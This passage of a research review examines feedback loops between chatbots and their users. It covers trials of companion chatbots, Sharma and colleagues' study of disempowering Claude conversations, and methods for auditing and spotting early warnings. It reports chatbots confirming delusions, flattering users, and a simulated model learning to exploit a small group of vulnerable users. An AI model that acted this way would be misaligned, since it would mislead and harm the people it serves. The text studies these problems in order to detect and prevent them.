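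The effect grows if laws and institutions follow the population's values. In the paper's equations, when they move towards the average person as strongly as experience moves people towards them, social change proceeds at half the pace that outside events such as new technology would otherwise set. Once everyone has an assistant, it proceeds at a third of the pace those events would otherwise set. Assistants slow people's adaptation, which in turn slows the institutions that follow them.

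The proposed remedy is an assistant that reduces its influence when its user has fallen behind and updates its picture of her faster. In simulations, doing both worked better than only reducing influence, which left an outdated picture in place that pulled the user back once she had adapted. But the assistant would need to know how far the user's values are from those that suit current conditions, which no existing instrument measures. The model also assumes that keeping up is good. The paper acknowledges that attachment to older values could protect people if the new norms eroded human rights.

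### Who chooses the reference data

Reference data carries the same risk for a whole population. In Wei and colleagues' model, with enough reference data, the starting point no longer affects the long-run outcome, which depends instead on the content and amount of that data. If people later have good reasons to want something else, fixed reference data keeps pulling the model, and through it their preferences, back towards the old mixture.

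Choosing the collection therefore means deciding what to preserve. Wei and colleagues offer a method to find the cheapest reference data that keeps selected features above a minimum. In one test, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the pictures, even though users preferred airplanes. The method's solution was 67% synthetic data, with each protected class making up about 24% of the reference data. With this mix, all four classes were still above 8% after 20 rounds. An evenly balanced collection with 50% synthetic data cost slightly less but left all four below the minimum.

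The optimal solution contained a few automobiles and no birds, cats, deer or dogs, because nobody had put them on the protected list. Leaving a language or political view off such a list could have serious consequences. Wei and colleagues note that the same method could be used to filter out particular content, and call on developers to be transparent about which features they preserve.

The people who select data may also be unrepresentative. Ferbach and colleagues cite the documentation of one collection of rated synthetic images, which warns that its raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* finds that values set centrally by a developer can erode differences between subcultures even if their members hardly influence one another.

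Reference data must also come from outside the loop to have its full effect. Suppose the generator of paintings and photographs trains on 70% synthetic data, which is below the 80% threshold. If 40% of its supposed reference data consists of selected model outputs that people have posted online, the actual synthetic share is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 82%. Paintings then settle at about 67% instead of 50%, although the developer still counts 30% of the training data as reference data.

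Adding real data helps even less when someone deliberately manipulates the synthetic data. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, mixed real photographs with synthetic ones that a simulated attacker had helped select. The real data moved the model back towards the original distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to protect it from the attack.

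Removing machine-made text and images would not fully solve the problem, because people who use a model may repeat its phrases and opinions in their own work. Material from before chatbots became common is free of this influence, but it doesn't reflect how people's values have changed since. A developer could instead collect new material from people who rarely use AI, but these people probably differ from everyone else in other ways too.

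## How to detect a harmful loop

The man who quarrelled with his brother now agrees with his chatbot more than he did two months ago, and the chatbot agrees with him more too. This may be a harmful feedback loop. But he could also have learned something true about his brother, or the company could have released a more agreeable model to everyone. To rule out such explanations, an investigator has to show four things:

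| What to show | Method | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The user changed | Measure the same people repeatedly | Taking a new mix of users for a change in the old ones |
| The system caused the change | Randomly assign people to the system or to a baseline policy, which can be a reference system or no system | Blaming the system for changes that would have happened anyway |
| The change feeds back | Stop the system from learning from the user, and compare | Taking one-way influence for a loop |
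| The result is harmful | State a standard, then check the facts or ask users later | Taking any change for harm |

Most safety tests look at single conversations, so they cannot show changes over time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts. A tester may learn little from one such remark, but a trend over many conversations can reveal a serious risk.

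### Trials that last for weeks

Randomised trials can show that a system changed its users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic. None of these assignments significantly affected outcomes such as loneliness and socialising with other people. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

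The same trial did show a change in a different outcome. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed whether participants would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a human, both or neither.

| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
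| None set | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Across all groups, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. That could have happened without the conversations, since many people were getting used to chatbots at the time. The difference between topics is better evidence that the conversations caused the rise.

However, the groups already differed by up to 11 points at the start, a gap that chance would rarely produce with about 330 people in each. Shi and colleagues had enrolled 2,539 people and excluded most of them, often for missing tasks or surveys, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. They adjusted for people's initial preference for an AI, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

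The trial also varied what people talked about more than how the chatbot behaved. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the behaviour by comparing an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one as the baseline policy. After three weeks, people with the agreeable version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family, but they did not spend less time with others.

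The effect on satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the agreeable chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Small trials can easily miss an effect of this size. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on social health, but it had only 183 participants. With two equal groups, a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

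A trial can also measure whether use increases demand. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with relationship-seeking versions of a chatbot left people 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship, on a 100-point scale, than a month with colder versions. In a separate trial with only one conversation, the difference a month later was not significant, so a single-session test would have missed the effect.

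Kirk and colleagues also reported that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This figure means little by itself, because random changes in the two measures would put about a quarter of people in that category. The randomised comparison is more informative, because one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, one additional person did for every 11.

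### Drift, dropouts and contaminated controls

People change during a trial for reasons unrelated to the system. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students became less lonely over a semester whether or not they had a well-being chatbot, probably because they were making friends. Loneliness fell faster among those with the chatbot, so the chatbot seems to have helped. Without a control group, it would have appeared responsible for the entire improvement.

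Longer studies usually lack random assignment and lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained use for companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing 63%, but this depends on assumptions about why people left. The missing users could include some who quit because the chatbot made them miserable and others who quit because they had found a partner.

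Control groups also become harder to keep free of chatbot use as chatbots spread. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and 8% did so weekly. If a third of a control group privately used a chatbot with the same effect as the one in the trial, the measured difference would shrink to two-thirds of the true effect, and the trial would need 2.25 times as many people to detect it. If only the weekly users were affected, the measured difference would shrink by about 8%. People whom chatbots had already changed before the trial may also change little more during it.

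### Cutting the return path

A trial that compares two chatbots can show that a system influences its users, but a loop also requires the users' changes to influence the system. The direct test is to stop the system from learning from its users and see whether they change less. The table shows what the two-variable model from the beginning predicts for the user's excess demand for agreement when both couplings are 0.3, and when the system still influences the user but no longer learns from him.

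| Round | Loop intact | Return path cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.51 |

After one round there is no difference, because the change in the user has not yet affected him through the system. After two rounds the difference is still small enough for noise to hide. By the tenth round, the excess has more than doubled in one case and halved in the other. Someone who stops the test too early could therefore find a strong influence on users and wrongly conclude that there is no loop.

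Resetting a chatbot's memory cuts one return path. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned people to one of three versions:

- One kept no information between sessions.
- One received a growing summary of the earlier sessions.
- One received a fixed summary of a survey that the person had completed before the trial.

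The version with the survey gives personalised replies but learns nothing from one day to the next, so comparing it with the version that remembers can separate the effect of a loop from the effect of personalisation.

How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice. Kirk and colleagues also gave some participants a chatbot that could access earlier chats. Those participants rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100, while the others rated theirs at 33.0. Memory had no significant effect on how much people enjoyed the conversations or on their psychological and social health, but it did make them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points.

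These results suggest that much of the change in users over a few weeks is one-way influence, which would occur even if the system learned nothing. They are weaker evidence against slow loops, partly because memory can affect only four sessions in a five-day trial. Akbulut and colleagues changed their chatbot's instructions after a pilot to stop it escalating the emotional content of conversations, so they tested a safer chatbot than the original. Resetting memory also doesn't stop users from influencing the system through retraining. Only a comparison of differently retrained models could test for that influence.

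### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

Company records cover far more people than any trial, and those people use the system for their own purposes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

By one standard of harm, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above nature when she otherwise would not, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

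By this standard, changing someone's behaviour is not harmful in itself, and neither is the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars. But a conversation seldom reveals what a person values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to such an outcome:

- *Reality distortion potential*: the chatbot could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
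- *Value judgement distortion potential*: the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether she is a good person.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the chatbot, such as what to write to a partner.

They also looked for four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user treats the chatbot as an authority, is emotionally attached to it, depends on it, or is vulnerable.

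Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, and the first step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 and 300,000 conversations, respectively. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

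The exact rates are uncertain because severe cases are rare. If the rater wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases it found would be false alarms. Agreement within one level can't rule this out, since that measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. But the differences between subjects are too large for such errors to explain easily.

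Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had done something that conflicted with their values, such as sending a message the chatbot had drafted, and then regretted it. These figures probably miss many cases, because people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot.

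### Approval and the rise over time

Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs, often including regret, of distorted judgements or actions. Users' ratings therefore indicated harm mainly when the users had recognised it themselves.

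Because of this pattern, training a system on users' ratings would encourage disempowering replies, but the pattern doesn't show that Claude's training did so. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, then used the reward model to choose among them. Stronger selection did not much change the share of disempowering replies, so the reward model did not encourage them as users' ratings would have, but it did not discourage them either.

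In a sample of over 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. A vicious loop could produce such a rise, but so could several other things:

- *Different subjects.* People brought more personal matters to Claude. This explains only part of the rise, because the share also rose within the riskiest subjects.
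- *New models.* Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharpest rise. But the increase took several months, while a new model alone should cause a sudden step.
- *More openness.* Users may have grown more willing to reveal problems they already had.
- *Different raters.* The people who rate conversations may have become more vulnerable on average, or may rate different things.

Under the last explanation, the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential can rise even if their number doesn't. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 have disempowerment potential. The model then improves, and the other 950 fall to 475 because people no longer complain about simple mistakes. The 50 are now part of 525, so their share has risen from 5% to 9.5%.

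Sharma and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right. They analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not show that any particular user changed over time. Within single conversations, they found that reality distortion usually escalated as users sought validation, received it and built on it. This pattern fits a fast loop, but it could also appear if a user arrived with a delusion that was already growing.

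### Finding a small group of users

A harmful loop may affect only a few people, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation in which a model learned to exploit 2% of its users. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable and 90% of their chats go wrong, while everyone else's go well. If all users chat equally often, 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%, of all chats are bad. The chance that a random audit of 100 chats contains none of them is:

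(1 − 0.018)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16

The audit misses the problem completely 16% of the time. Otherwise, it finds only about two bad chats, which look like isolated mistakes. An audit of 100 chats with vulnerable users would find about 90 and make the pattern obvious. For a problem as rare as the severe reality distortion described by Sharma and colleagues, a random audit would need about 3,900 chats for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

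Even an imperfect test for vulnerable users can help auditors find bad chats. If the test catches 80% of vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about a quarter of the flagged users are vulnerable. A sample of 100 chats from flagged users would contain about 22 bad ones, 12 times as many as a random sample. To estimate the overall rate of bad chats, auditors must weight the results for flagged and unflagged users by each group's share of all users, or they would greatly overestimate it.

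Trial averages hide harm to small groups. If a system lowers well-being by a full standard deviation in 2% of users and leaves the rest unaffected, the average falls by 0.02 standard deviations. A trial would need about 39,000 people per group to detect this reliably. A trial of only these vulnerable users would need about 16 per group, but deliberately exposing them to a suspect system would be unethical.

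### Tests with invented users

Testing with invented users avoids that ethical problem. In a *matched-user test*, two invented users make the same request but differ in one trait. A tester might ask for advice about quitting a job, once with a stored note that the user makes independent decisions and once with a note that he is easily led. The tester repeats each version many times because replies vary by chance. Raters then judge the replies without seeing the notes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments with memory profiles worked on a similar principle.

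A good adviser speaks differently to a frightened person than to a calm one, so a difference between two replies doesn't by itself mean that one is worse. Raters therefore need a standard of harm that applies to both users, such as whether the reply leaves out a serious risk.

The test works only if the tester varies the right trait. Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat people differently based on their favourite colour, which few testers would think to check. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 possible users. Changing one trait at a time requires testing only 11, but misses behaviour that depends on a combination, such as being both lonely and in debt. For clues, testers can check real data for kinds of users who give unusually high ratings to replies that outside raters consider bad. They also need to continue the conversation for several turns, because the relevant trait may show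 only in how the user responds.

Matched-user tests detect unequal treatment at one moment. To study how it develops, researchers can follow *simulated users over many rounds*, updating both the users and the system each time. Unlike real people, simulated users can be copied exactly, so researchers can give one copy the real system and the other a baseline policy, then measure how far apart they drift. They can also run the same pair with the return path cut. But simulated users change only according to their designers' assumptions or the data used to build them. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users, for example, made one recommender look much better than it was. Running a simulation under several assumptions, including that exposure has no lasting effect, shows which conclusions depend on those assumptions.

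*Audits with artificial accounts*, like those of TikTok described earlier, test a real service without the company's help. Because the accounts follow fixed rules, these audits can show what the service selects but can't reveal a feedback loop between the service and its users.

An auditor could add test accounts whose interest in a subject grows a little each time the service shows it. If the service soon shows these accounts far more of that subject than it shows accounts with fixed interests, it is amplifying the change. This test would measure the system's half of the loop under realistic conditions. The auditor would still need a trial with people to learn whether their interests grow in the same way.

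### Early warnings

Falling diversity, as in the simulations of lock-in, may be an early sign of a harmful loop. For example, a user may bring fewer subjects to a chatbot or consult fewer people. But a student revising for an exam also narrows her interests for a while, so falling diversity is stronger evidence if it falls further than it does among similar people under a baseline policy.

Another sign is a growing gap between how users rate conversations at the time and how they judge them later. If ratings rise each month but users think less of the same conversations a few weeks later, the system is probably learning to please them at their own expense. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that this sign would work better for actions than for beliefs, because most users who had adopted a false belief showed no regret. Independent fact-checking is more reliable for beliefs.

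The most general warning sign is slower recovery from small disturbances, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. In the two-variable model, a disturbance is multiplied by the growth factor each round, so it fades if the factor is below 1. If an unusually flattering conversation makes both the man and his chatbot more inclined to agree, the effect lasts longer the closer the factor is to 1. As the factor approaches 1, the ups and downs also become larger, because new random disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded.

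| Coupling b | Growth factor | Rounds until half of a disturbance has faded | Variance of the ups and downs, relative to no coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 | 13.5 | 3.7 |
| 0.19 | 0.99 | 69 | 18 |

In every row the loop is still stable, and the average excess is zero. A company that tracked only averages would see nothing wrong, even in the last row, where a slightly stronger coupling would make the excess grow without limit.

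No one seems to have tested for critical slowing down in loops between people and AI systems. The closest evidence comes from conversations between people. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) analysed 652 discussions among Wikipedia editors, some of which turned hostile. In the ones that did, the speakers' word choice and emotional tone fluctuated more beforehand, as the theory predicts. The strongest effect was 0.36 standard deviations, which means that a discussion that later turned hostile would fluctuate more than one that stayed civil in only about 60% of comparisons. The measure of emotional tone also used messages from later in the same discussion, which a real warning system would not have.

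*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) used conversations between people and an AI to try to detect sudden improvements and collapses in the relationship. Improvements were easier to detect than collapses, and mostly within the session in which they happened. Poor conversations tended to damage the relationship within the same session instead of gradually over several. If that holds more widely, some collapses will happen without recovery from disturbances gradually slowing first. The sample was small, and the study did not measure this recovery.

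Results from other fields are mixed. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) found signs of slowing down in 88.2% of students before they dropped out, but notes that a sudden event, such as a move to another town, can come too fast for any warning. *Network resilience*, a 2020 review, describes similar signals before episodes of depression but adds that slowing down does not always mean a sudden change is coming. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) did not find the signal where one might have expected it. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) shows that some systems instead recover faster and fluctuate less before they change.

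False alarms would be a serious problem if harmful loops are rare. Suppose 2% of users are heading for one, and a warning system flags 88% of them but also 10% of everyone else. About 85% of the warnings would be false. Such a warning could justify a closer look or a more cautious chatbot, but not a conclusion about any individual.

Early warnings also need many measurements of the same person. One study in the depression review recorded people's emotions ten times a day over 239 days. A chatbot company could collect comparable data without asking any questions, but it would have to track people through their most private conversations. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by studying single conversations and having a model summarise groups of them, which protected users' privacy but hid any gradual change. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to share their full histories. But Mitchell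 and colleagues point out that people who agree to such studies differ from those who don't, and may behave differently when they know someone is watching.
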